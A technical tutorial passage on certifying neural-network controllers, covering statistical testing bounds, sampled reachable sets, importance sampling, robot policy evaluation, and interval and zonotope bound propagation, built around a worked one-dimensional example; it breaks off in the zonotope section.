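# Certifying neural controllers by statistical testing, interval and zonotope bounds, exact reachability and Lyapunov functions

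## The claim to be certified and the example used throughout

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes in measurements, such as a car's speed and the distance to the car ahead, and outputs a command, such as an acceleration. Engineers usually train it, either to imitate an existing controller or by trial and error in simulation. The result often works well, but nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so engineers can't check that rule by reading it. Certifying a neural controller means producing evidence that the system it steers will behave as required, in a form that others can examine.

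Four families of methods produce this evidence. Statistical testing runs many simulations from random starts. Interval and zonotope methods compute sets guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach (a zonotope is a symmetric, flat-sided shape that computers can handle with little computation). Exact reachability computes the set of reachable states without including any others. Lyapunov methods look for an energy-like function that decreases along every run, which proves convergence for all time. These methods establish different things, and their certificates are easy to confuse.

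### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant and describe with equations how its state changes. The state is the list of numbers that determines what happens next; for a car it might be position, speed and acceleration. The controller's output goes into the plant and the plant's state goes back into the controller, so the two form a closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one turn of the loop as two steps. The network N computes a command u = N(x) from the current state x. The plant P then moves to the next state, P(x, u), from which the next turn starts.

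The network is a chain of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation that matters most here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with only ReLU activations is piecewise affine, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Exact methods depend on this property, which networks with smooth activations such as tanh lack.

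Most plants move continuously, while a digital controller acts at intervals. The standard arrangement is sample-and-hold, in which the network reads the state and computes a command at each control instant, and the command stays fixed until the next. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) describes such a loop as time-triggered, with a fixed control step. With a control period of 0.1 s, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 3 metres on one unchanged command. A model in which the network responds continuously therefore describes a different loop, and verifying it may give a different result. A proof that covers only the control instants also leaves open what happens between them. Schilling and Zimmermann acknowledge this limit and work in discrete time, ignoring intermediate states.

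Verifying the network by itself is not enough, although methods for doing so are better developed. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural drug-delivery system, points out that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. The example that follows is small enough to show why.

### The running example

The state is a single number x, and k counts control steps. The plant is

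x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k).

With no control (u = 0) this plant is unstable. The state grows by 20% per step, so a start at 1 passes 6 within ten steps. The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The loop may start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The two claims to certify are that |x| stays at most 1 for 10 steps and that x converges to 0.

Both claims are true, and a little algebra shows it. If x is positive or zero, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so u = −x. If x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so again u = −x. The network is a roundabout way of writing u = −x, and the true loop is

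x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − x(k) = 0.2 x(k).

Every step shrinks the state to a fifth of its size.

Swapping the two signs in the network changes its output to u = +x, which still lies in [−1, 1] for inputs in [−1, 1]. Any check of the network's output range therefore gives the same answer for both controllers, and only a check that includes the plant can distinguish the good controller from the bad one. With the signs swapped, the loop is x(k+1) = 2.2 x(k), which leaves [−1, 1] on the first step from any start beyond about 0.45 in either direction.

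The algebra above was easy because the network has only two neurons. A verification program starts from the weights and isn't told that the network simplifies to u = −x. Over [−1, 1] both neurons are unstable, which means that the input to each can be negative or positive, so no single straight line describes either of them. Suppose the program bounds each term separately. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so u lies in [−1, 1]. The term 1.2x lies in [−1.2, 1.2], so the program bounds the next state by [−2.2, 2.2]. The true range is [−0.2, 0.2]. The computed bound is valid but loose, because it ignores the fact that u = −1 only when x = 1. Much of the work on verifying neural controllers goes into keeping track of such dependencies between variables.

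### From single runs to sets of runs

The initial set contains every state the loop may start from, which is [−1, 1] in the running example. The horizon is the length of time, or the number of control steps, that a claim covers, and it is 10 steps for the claim about |x|. The reachable set at step k contains every state the loop can be in at that step after starting anywhere in the initial set. In the example, it is [−0.2, 0.2] after one step, [−0.04, 0.04] after two, and about [−0.0000001, 0.0000001] after ten.

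Computing the reachable set exactly is intractable in general for nonlinear plants under neural control, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier. The practical substitute is an enclosure (or over-approximation), a computed set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure avoids the bad states, so does the loop. Conservatism is how much larger an enclosure is than the set it encloses. For example, the interval [−2.2, 2.2] is a valid enclosure of [−0.2, 0.2], but it is eleven times as wide and cannot show that |x| stays at most 1.

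### Safety, reaching and stability

A safety claim requires that the loop never enter an unsafe set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states this as a condition on every step t up to the horizon: the reachable set at step t does not intersect the unsafe set for that step. The unsafe set may change over time, which allows for moving obstacles. In the running example, the unsafe set is everything with |x| > 1 at every step.

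A reaching claim requires the loop to enter a goal set no later than a deadline. In the formulation of Akinwande and colleagues, the run from each start must be in the goal at some step no later than the horizon. Runs from different starts may arrive at different times, and a run need not stay in the goal after arriving.

A stability claim requires the loop to converge to a target state. It sets no deadline for convergence and covers all future time. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges. In the running example, this region is the whole real line, although the claim only requires it to contain [−1, 1].

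The benchmarks of ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" between verification tools, show how people write such claims in practice. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve benchmarks. In one, a cart with a rotating weight must keep all four of its state variables within [−2, 2] for 20 s, which is a safety claim. In another, a simple car model must reach a small box around the origin within 10 s. In a third, a navigating robot must avoid an obstacle for 6 s and end in its goal region, which combines safety and reaching.

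Some claims use the language of stability but cover only a finite horizon, so they are not stability claims. The quadrotor benchmark requires a controller that will "stabilize" the altitude between 0.94 and 1.06, with a horizon of 5 s. The cart-pole benchmark, a pole balanced on a moving cart, requires the cart's position and two further state variables to lie within 0.001 of zero from second 8 to second 10, so a pole that topples in second 11 still satisfies it. A reader who sees "stabilize" in a certificate should first check the horizon.

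Schilling and Zimmermann prove that no algorithm can decide, for every neural control loop, whether it stays safe for all time rather than up to a fixed horizon. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose whole memory is a line number and two counters, and whose instructions are "add one", "subtract one" and "jump if zero". No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever halts. They build a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one instruction of the machine, and pair it with a plant that returns the command as the new state. Each turn of the loop then executes one instruction, and the loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the machine halts. A general decision procedure for unlimited-time reachability would therefore solve the halting problem. Six hidden layers and a single starting state are enough.

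The theorem rules out a method that always answers. Proofs about particular loops are still possible (the running example takes one line of algebra), and a Lyapunov function provides such a proof when somebody can find one. If the horizon is fixed, the obstacle disappears for plants that, like a ReLU network, map a polyhedron (a region with flat sides) to a finite union of polyhedra. A program can then compute the reachable sets exactly, one step at a time, up to the horizon.

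### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A method is sound if it never declares a false claim verified. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the claim is true or false. A method that returns "unknown" for every claim is sound, so a sound method is not necessarily useful.

Verification tools return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the tool has proved the claim for every start in the initial set. "Falsified" means that it has found a concrete run that violates the claim. "Unknown" means that it has done neither. According to Li and colleagues, a falsifier usually searches for a violating input first, since finding one disproves the claim with little computation. If it finds none, the verifier computes one quick set of bounds, which are sound but may be too loose to prove the claim. If they are, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits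 the region into parts and bounds each one until it has proved the claim for every part or found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues say that this splitting restores the completeness that verifiers lose by using loose bounds.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to decide a claim only if it has enough time. In practice it runs under a time limit, and when that runs out it returns "unknown" like any other verifier. An "unknown" therefore depends on the tool and the time limit as much as on the loop. In the running example, a verifier that stops at the enclosure [−2.2, 2.2] has to return "unknown", even though the claim is true by a wide margin.

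A simulated violation is not enough to call a claim "falsified", because an ordinary simulation solves the plant's equations only approximately, and the numerical error could make a safe run appear to violate the claim. CORA, one of the tools in the ARCH competition, starts with random simulations. When one violates the claim, CORA recomputes that run with sound set-based methods because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, simulations are not sound.

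With Lyapunov functions, the verdict applies to a candidate function. The verifier checks whether this function decreases everywhere it should. If the verdict is "falsified", that candidate fails, but the loop may still be stable, and a better candidate may prove it.

### What each method delivers

| Method | Claims it can address | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | Safety and reaching, up to a horizon | A bound on the probability of failure under a chosen distribution of starts, or a failing run |
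| Interval and zonotope enclosures | Safety and reaching, up to a horizon | A proof for every start, or "unknown" |
| Exact reachability | Safety and reaching, up to a horizon, when network and plant are both piecewise affine | A decision, true or false, given enough time |
| Lyapunov function | Stability; also safety without a horizon, and reaching when the rate of decrease is known | A proof for unlimited time, or no answer if nobody finds a valid function |

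Testing has the widest scope because it needs only a simulator. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats the system as a black box because it may be too complex for formal verification, and real-world trials may be dangerous during development. However, testing yields a probability of failure that applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the starts. Suppose the controller in the running example had a defect that made it fail only from starts between 0.9999 and 1. A uniform draw from [−1, 1] lands there once in 20,000 times on average, so it would be true that the failure probability is below 0.1%, but false that |x| stays at most 1 for 10 steps from every start. The probability is useful if starts in practice resemble the random draws, but it gives little assurance if an adversary chooses them or the environment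 happens to produce the bad ones more often.

Enclosures and exact sets cover every initial state, however unlikely, but their proofs normally hold only up to the horizon. They extend to all future time if the loop's rules never change and an enclosure at some later step lies inside the initial set, with no violation on the way, because the same argument can then be repeated from that step. The running example meets this condition after one step, since [−0.2, 0.2] lies inside [−1, 1]. This proves only that x stays bounded. Proving that x converges to 0 requires a quantity that shrinks over time, such as a Lyapunov function.

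A Lyapunov function can prove that runs converge to a target state. It is zero at that state, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every run. In the discrete-time theorem that Li and colleagues use, the function must decrease by at least a fixed fraction of its value at every step, throughout a region that no run leaves. Every run that starts in the region then converges to the target. The fixed fraction also limits how many steps the function can take to fall below a given value, so the theorem gives deadlines as well.

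### A realistic claim: adaptive cruise control

The cruise control benchmark of the 2026 ARCH competition is a good specimen of a claim as engineers write it. A car follows another car, and the car in front suddenly slows down. Each car has a position, a speed v and an acceleration a, and the acceleration follows its command c with a lag:

rate of change of a = −2a + 2c − 0.0001 v².

The last term is air drag. The lead car's command is −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's command every 0.1 s, from the set speed of 30, the desired time gap of 1.4 s, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Sasaki and colleagues give no unit for distance, but metres fit the numbers. The initial set is:

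- lead car: position between 90 and 110, speed between 32 and 32.2, acceleration 0
- following car: position between 10 and 11, speed between 30 and 30.2, acceleration 0

For the next 5 s (50 control periods), the distance between the cars, D_rel, must satisfy D_rel ≥ D_safe, where D_safe = 10 + 1.4 · v_ego and v_ego is the speed of the following car.

All four tools in the competition verified this claim, though one used continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold. The benchmark is described as a test of whether the cars collide, but its formula is far stricter. It requires a gap of 52 at a speed of 30, so a run can violate the claim while the cars are still far apart. However, the claim covers only one braking command. It does not cover a lead car that brakes at −3 or a following car that starts at 35.

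The 5 s horizon is the weakest part of the claim. In the least favourable start, the cars are 79 apart and the following car is travelling at 30.2. If that car ignores the one ahead and holds its speed, solving the lead car's equations by hand gives a gap of about 67 after 5 s. The required gap is 52.28, so the inattentive car still meets the claim. It would break the claim between the sixth and the seventh second.

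## Statistical testing and the number of runs it needs

Most problems with a statistical bound on the failure probability arise before the first run, when the tester decides how to sample the initial states and what counts as a failure.

### From a count of failures to a bound

The tester first chooses a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances (outside influences such as wind or sensor noise). The running example has no disturbances, and its starting state is distributed uniformly over [−1, 1]. Before running any simulations, the tester also writes down the pass criterion, here that |x| stays at most 1 for 10 steps, and the number of runs N. The tester then makes N independent draws from the distribution, runs one simulation for each, and counts the failures, k.

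The last step turns the count into a bound. If the true failure probability is e, the chance of at most k failures in N runs is

Bin(k, N, e) = Σ C(N, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(N−j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of N. This chance falls as e rises. The tester picks a small number β and looks for the largest e at which the chance is still at least β. At any larger e, a count as low as k would be a fluke rarer than β. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, call this step binomial tail inversion. It has no closed form in general, but a computer finds e by bisection in no time.

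With confidence 1 − β, the resulting certificate bounds the failure probability by e. The confidence is below 1 because the randomly drawn test runs may happen to include unusually few failures. A tester who always uses β = 0.01 will issue a false bound about once in a hundred certificates.

With zero failures the algebra is short. The chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)^N, and requiring it to be at least β gives

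p ≤ 1 − β^(1/N), or, solved for the number of runs, N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 requires ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 = −4.60517 / −0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.9, so the tester needs 4,603 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million. After N runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is close to ln(1/β)/N, where 1 − β is the confidence level. Lowering the bound tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more.

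The required number of runs does not depend on the dimension of the state or the size of the network, because each run contributes only a pass or a fail. For the cruise control benchmark, 4,603 runs of 50 control periods require 230,150 evaluations of a network with 100 neurons, which a laptop can handle easily. But 4.6 million physical trials of 5 s each would take about 266 days of nonstop driving.

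The zero-failure plan needs fewer runs than plans that allow failures, but it can reject good controllers. A controller with a true failure probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed maximum, has only a 63% chance of completing 4,603 runs without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow up to two failures, establishing the same bound takes about 8,400 runs, and this controller passes about 95% of the time.

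The phrase "in advance" is essential. Suppose a controller fails once in 1,000 runs, and the tester discards any batch that contains a failure and runs another. A single batch has no failures 1% of the time, but at least one of the first ten has none almost 10% of the time, so a certificate that mentions only the last batch is worthless. Repairing the controller also resets the count, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

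### A flaw that 4,603 runs usually miss

One extra neuron is enough to give the running example the narrow defect supposed in the previous section:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 8000 · ReLU(x − 0.9998).

The new neuron outputs zero below x = 0.9998, so nothing changes there. Above that point the command climbs steeply. From x = 1 the next state is 0.2 + 8000 · 0.0002 = 1.8, and the one after that is about 6,400. The claim that |x| stays at most 1 now fails from starts above 0.9999, an interval of width 0.0001. Three successive weights of 20 in a deep network multiply to 8000, so a network can be this steep without any single weight that large.

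Each uniform draw hits that interval with probability 0.00005, so the chance that 4,603 runs all miss it is 0.99995^4603, or about 79%. If they all miss, the tester certifies a failure probability below 0.001. About 92,000 runs would hit the flaw at least once with 99% probability, but a tester who doesn't know the width of the flaw has no reason to choose that number.

In operation, this controller may fail far more often than 0.00005 of the time. If a mechanical stop holds the state at exactly 1 before the loop is switched on, the controller fails every time.

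### Estimating a reachable set from samples

Besides a pass rate, testers often want a set that contains the states the loop reaches, which they can compare with several unsafe sets or give to a planner. Three statistical techniques produce such sets with a probabilistic guarantee. These sets are not enclosures in the sense of the previous section, because a small fraction of runs may end outside them.

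The holdout method works with a set from any source, including a guess. The tester draws M fresh runs, counts how many end outside the set, and inverts the binomial tail as before. The runs must be fresh because a set drawn around old runs contains them by construction. In the original running example, someone might propose [−0.2, 0.2] for the first step. If 4,603 fresh runs all landed inside it, they would bound the probability of landing outside at 0.001.

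Split conformal prediction adjusts the size of a set to a chosen error rate α. The tester picks a score that measures how far out a run is, for example |x(1)|, computes it on K calibration runs, and sorts the scores in increasing order. The threshold is the score at position (K + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the set contains every state whose score is at most the threshold. With K = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-largest score, and the set in the running example is approximately [−0.19, 0.19].

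The textbook guarantee for this procedure is 95% coverage on average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn, but the tester has only one. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, coverage falls below 95% in 43.6% of draws with these numbers. The remedy is a more cautious threshold, here the second-largest score instead of the fifth-largest. To be 95% confident of 95% coverage, the tester needs at least 59 calibration runs, as given by the zero-failure formula with p = β = 0.05. When Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times, coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of draws with the cautious threshold and in 44.2% with the textbook one.

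Scenario optimization finds the set and its guarantee together. The tester chooses a family of shapes with d adjustable parameters and computes the smallest member that contains all N samples. An interval [a, b] has two parameters, which the smallest and largest samples fix. These are the support samples, the ones whose removal would change the answer. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) gives the bound for convex problems of this kind as the binomial tail with k = d − 1. Fitting an interval to 4,603 runs therefore has the same effect on the bound as one observed failure, raising it from 0.0010 to 0.0014 at 99% confidence. Discarding r outlying samples to get a smaller set counts as r further failures.

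For non-convex shapes, the tester has to count the support samples after solving, by removing each sample in turn and solving again. This procedure is called wait-and-judge. A 2025 study by Dietrich and colleagues compared it with the holdout method on 3,000 samples at β = 10⁻⁹. For the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two states, wait-and-judge took about 22 minutes and bounded the probability outside the set at 0.035. The holdout method, which fitted the set to 1,500 samples and tested it on the other 1,500, took 10 to 15 seconds and gave a bound of 0.018. For a six-state quadrotor model, wait-and-judge took 5.5 hours and gave 0.051, while the holdout method took under a minute and gave 0.019. The holdout figures come from the best of nine ways to split the data. Choosing the best split afterwards would seriously weaken the guarantee at β = 0.05 but hardly matters at 10⁻⁹. With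 only ten test samples, the holdout bound was 0.874, the value the zero-failure formula gives for ten clean runs.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, worked out how the three guarantees relate. The binomial tail can be written as a beta distribution, so the holdout and conformal bounds come from the same function. Unlike the holdout bound, conformal prediction requires the tester to fix α before seeing the calibration data. The conformal guarantee therefore doesn't hold if the tester counts how many runs leave the set and derives α from that count. Dietrich and her co-authors find this error in a 2024 paper by Lin and Bansal on neural reachable tubes.

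The mistake invalidates the proof, but correcting it changes the bound only a little. The correction replaces β with β/(K + 1) so that the conformal guarantee holds for all K + 1 possible counts at once. The corrected bound is always looser than the holdout bound. In their experiments on the Duffing oscillator, the corrected bound was 0.0280 and the holdout bound was 0.0226 with 1,500 samples. With 15,000 samples, they were 0.0084 and 0.0073.

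Conformal prediction is even more closely linked to scenario optimization. O'Sullivan and colleagues had shown that sorting the scores and dropping the k largest is a scenario problem with a single parameter, the threshold. Dietrich and colleagues prove that the two methods return identical sets when their parameters match. The theorem seems more useful for understanding the methods than for computing with them. Dietrich and colleagues found the matching equations numerically unstable, and for 1,047 samples at β = 10⁻⁹ the equations give an error rate near 0.00002, which is below 1/1,047, so no samples would be discarded. They did find that with 72,347 samples both methods shrank the set by almost the same amount. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction cut the volume by 3.2 and the scenario program cut it by 0.2. They recommend the holdout method when a set already exists, and scenario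 optimization when the set and its guarantee have to come from the same data.

All these guarantees hold for the distribution that produced the samples. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when that distribution changes, using a noisy linear system with five states. They calibrated two kinds of set directly on states reached from random starts with random inputs, and both covered about 98% of new runs from the same distribution. When the starts moved to the corners of the initial set and the controller held its input at an extreme value, coverage fell to 66.7% for one and 11.3% for the other. Their own method calibrates the error of a prediction model instead of the states. Its coverage stayed above 99%, but its sets were nearly six times as large in volume. Such changes matter for certification because engineers often record data before they finish the controller.

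### The cost of recovering the shape

The flawed neuron extends the reachable set after one step from [−0.2, 0.2] to [−0.2, 1.8]. All of the extra length comes from starts above 0.9998, which a uniform draw produces once in 10,000 times on average. There is a 63% chance that 4,603 runs contain no such start, and any method that fits a set closely around the samples then returns roughly [−0.2, 0.2]. The probabilistic guarantee still holds, because this set misses only 0.0001 of the runs, but its upper end is about 1.6 below that of the true reachable set.

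The usual measure of that second kind of error is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, asked how many samples it takes to make this distance small. Their answer is on the order of

(e^(LT) / r)^n,

where n is the dimension of the state, T the horizon, r the Hausdorff distance the tester will accept, and L the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, which limits how quickly two nearby runs can separate. Over the horizon their distance can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT). A region of size r in the reachable set may therefore come from a region of size r/e^(LT) in the initial set, and in n dimensions the probability of hitting it shrinks with the n-th power.

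The theorem needs assumptions to exclude hopeless cases. The initial set must have no spikes or slivers, which Liu and colleagues express by requiring that balls of some fixed radius fill it completely. The sampling density must stay above a fixed fraction of the uniform density everywhere. The dynamics must follow rules that do not change over time. Under these conditions they prove a bound in each direction. About that many samples, up to constants and a logarithm, suffice to put some sample within r of every reachable state. Conversely, if R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set, and

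N < (e^(LT) R / r)^n · ln(1/(2β)) / 2^(n+1),

then every method of estimation fails with probability above β on at least one system in the class. Cleverer processing of the same random samples does not help.

The lower bound on the number of samples grows quickly with the number of states. With LT = 1, an accuracy of a tenth of R, and β = 0.01, it is about 12 million samples for six states, as in the cruise control benchmark, and about 78 trillion for twelve. Bounding a failure probability takes the same 4,603 runs in both cases.

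These are worst-case figures, and many control loops are far from the worst case. A good controller makes runs converge, but L bounds only the speed of change and does not reflect whether the change is a contraction. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two, three and four links under a tracking controller, which gives 4, 6 and 8 state variables, and fitted the rate at which the error fell as samples were added. From their slopes, halving the error took about 12, 27 and 65 times as many samples, whereas the worst-case rate implies 16, 64 and 256. The factor still grows with each joint. When they chose starting states adversarially, based on earlier endpoints, the factor for the largest arm dropped from 65 to about 23. They describe this as an improvement in constants but not in scaling. Over the range they tested, though, the slopes were also steeper, and the lower bound covers only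 independent samples.

Enlarging a sampled set by a safety margin can make its guarantee certain, but Dietrich and colleagues (2025) show why this is rarely worthwhile. In a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, a failure region of probability ε can itself be a ball of radius ε^(1/d). Even for ε = 0.001 and d = 6, that radius is 0.32. The margin must be large enough to cover whatever happens inside this region, so shrinking the margin to a useful size takes a number of samples exponential in d. The method also requires a known Lipschitz constant, with which one can often compute a proper enclosure instead.

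### Making rare failures less rare

Plain testing uses nearly all its runs on starting states that don't lead to failure. Importance sampling draws starting states from a different distribution, called the proposal, which favours states where failure is more likely, and then corrects for the bias. Each failing run gets a weight w, which is its probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the proposal. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the original distribution.

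This works well on the flawed controller if someone suspects the right place. Suppose half of the runs start uniformly in [0.999, 1] and the other half uniformly in [−1, 1]. Each run now hits the flaw with probability 0.05 instead of 0.00005, so 4,603 runs produce about 230 failures. Each failure has a weight of almost exactly 0.001, so the estimate is 230 · 0.001 / 4,603 = 0.00005.

Turning the estimate into a certificate is harder, because weighted outcomes are no longer simple passes and fails and the binomial bound does not apply. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a replacement. They always mix some of the original distribution into the proposal, as in the example, which caps the weights at a known value W (2 for an even mixture). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

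Z + √(2V · ln(2/β) / N) + 7W · ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the average weighted outcome and V its sample variance. In their test, a car had to brake behind another, and the set of supposedly safe starts assumed braking at 8 m/s² while the simulated car managed only 3. The gap between bound and true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, against 1/√N for the binomial bound.

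Because W is never below 1, the last term is at least 12.4/N at 99% confidence, while N clean runs of plain testing give a bound of 4.6/N. In the flawed example the certified bound is 0.0054, which is about a hundred times the estimate and five times the bound that 4,603 clean plain runs would give. By this arithmetic, the new bound is tighter than plain testing's only where plain testing would already have found at least twenty failures. Importance sampling is good for finding and measuring failures in a controller that almost never fails, but it is poorly suited to certifying that failures are absent.

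Testers usually don't know in advance which proposal distribution will produce failures often, so adaptive methods search for one. Gao and Karniadakis (2025) describe the cross-entropy method in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*. It starts with an ordinary batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failing, fits a distribution to them, draws the next batch from that distribution, and repeats. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) builds on subset simulation, which splits the rare event into a chain of nested, more frequent events. If each of six stages has probability 0.1 given the stage before, the rare event has probability one in a million, but a tester can estimate each 0.1 with a few hundred runs.

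Both approaches need a graded measure of how close a run came to failure, and that measure has to lead towards the failures. If the same narrow spike is moved from the edge of the initial set to x = 0.3, starts on either side of it lead to a next state near 0.06, far from the limit of 1, while starts near −1 and 1 lead to ±0.2. An adaptive search that ranks runs by |x(1)| then moves towards the two ends, away from the spike, and reports a failure probability of zero.

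Several separate failure regions cause a related problem. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the estimate is unbiased only if the proposal covers the whole failure region. Suppose the controller has a second flaw, also of probability 0.00005, that the tester's even mixture does not target. In 89% of cases, none of the 4,603 runs hits it, and the estimate settles at half the true value, with a small variance that makes it look accurate. In most of the other cases, one run hits it with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps about tenfold. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a tester usually performs only one. Gao and Karniadakis report that the standard adaptive method becomes unstable in this situation. They add a heavy-tailed component to the proposal so that it keeps exploring, which reduces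 the risk of missing a region but does not remove it.

If the goal is only to find out whether a failure exists, the weights are unnecessary, and searching directly for a failing run (falsification) works better.

### Large learned robot policies

For some controllers, testing is the only method available. One example is a policy that uses camera images to control two arms as they core an apple. A verifier would need plant equations, and nobody can write equations for what the camera will show or exactly how the knife will contact the fruit.

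*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) reports one of the more careful evaluations of such policies. The team, from the Toyota Research Institute, trained large models on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations and compared them with policies trained for a single task. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, they generally ran 200 per combination. They made the comparisons blind and in random order. For each success rate, they plotted the range of values compatible with the data, which runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.63 for 25 successes in 50 trials.

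In simulation, the large model fine-tuned on the task beat the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered conditions. On one task, turning a cup upside down, it succeeded in 33.5% of 200 runs. In 89 of those runs the robot never moved from its initial pose, which the success rate alone does not show.

Fifty trials can separate a good policy from a mediocre one, but they give only a weak bound on a policy's failure probability. If all 50 succeed, the failure probability is below 8.8% at 99% confidence, and even 1,800 trials without a failure on a single task would only lower that bound to about 0.26%. The team wanted to compare policies, not certify them, so they deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see.

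Real trials are slow, so much recent work tries to get more information from each one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test for comparing two policies that lets the evaluator check the results after each trial and stop once the evidence suffices, without the increase in false positives that repeated checking normally causes. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than a batch of fixed size, and scores for partial progress separated policies sooner than plain success or failure. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) fits a statistical model of performance across object poses, camera positions and similar factors, and uses it to pick the next trial likely to be most informative. Over 2,331 real evaluations, this typically saved at least 20 to 40% of the trials. But trials picked this way are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the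 binomial formula does not apply to their failure count. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones, which keep the confidence interval valid for the real robot. The interval is narrower than real trials alone would give, but only where the simulator predicts real outcomes well.

Papers on learned control often omit the number of trials, which a reader needs to compute any of the bounds in this section. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands and found the number of trials behind a reported success rate in only 70. The true number may be somewhat higher, since Abuelsamen counted any figure he failed to find as missing. He found a success criterion in 98 papers, and no two criteria were the same.

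## Bounding a network's output with intervals and zonotopes

An enclosure method pushes a whole set of states through the network and the plant, using rules that keep every reachable state, rather than simulating one initial state at a time. How much larger the computed set is than the true one depends mainly on how the method represents sets. One control step of the running example shows how the representations differ.

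### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. An affine layer with weights W and biases b computes Wx + b. If the input box has centre m and half-widths r, the smallest box around the output has centre Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For example, a neuron that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ with both inputs in [0, 1] has centre −0.5 and half-width 2.5, so its output lies in [−3, 2]. Because ReLU never decreases as its input grows, applying it to both ends of an interval gives the exact output range, which is [0, 2] here.

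Bounding a network this way takes about twice as much computation as running it, because each layer requires two matrix-vector products instead of one. For L layers of n neurons, that is about 2Ln² multiplications. The cruise control network, with five inputs and one output, has 1,720 weights, so bounding it takes 3,440 multiplications.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, break a ReLU network into elementary operations and give the interval rule for each, which makes it easy to see where the bounds lose precision. The rules for multiplying by a constant, adding two independent quantities and applying a ReLU are exact. The rule for duplication, x → (x, x), is not, and duplication happens whenever two neurons take the same input. The true image of [−1, 1] under duplication is the diagonal segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1).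 The interval rule returns the whole square around it, including points such as (1, −1), where the two copies of x differ.

Intervals give the loose bound [−2.2, 2.2] on the next state in the running example because x appears three times, once in each of the two neurons and once in the plant's term 1.2x. The interval bound on the command, [−1, 1], is exact, so the looseness arises only when the plant adds 1.2x. If the signs in the network are swapped, intervals give the same bound on the next state, but it is exact for that controller.

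### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_p g_p, with every weight e_i in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the centre and the vectors g_i are the generators. Each coordinate ranges over its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its generator entries. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], written as x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. A zonotope represents dependence between coordinates by letting them share weights. The pair (e₁, e₂) fills a square, while (e₁, e₁) is the diagonal line that intervals could not represent.

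Affine maps are exact on zonotopes, because

W(c + Σ e_i g_i) + b = (Wc + b) + Σ e_i (W g_i).

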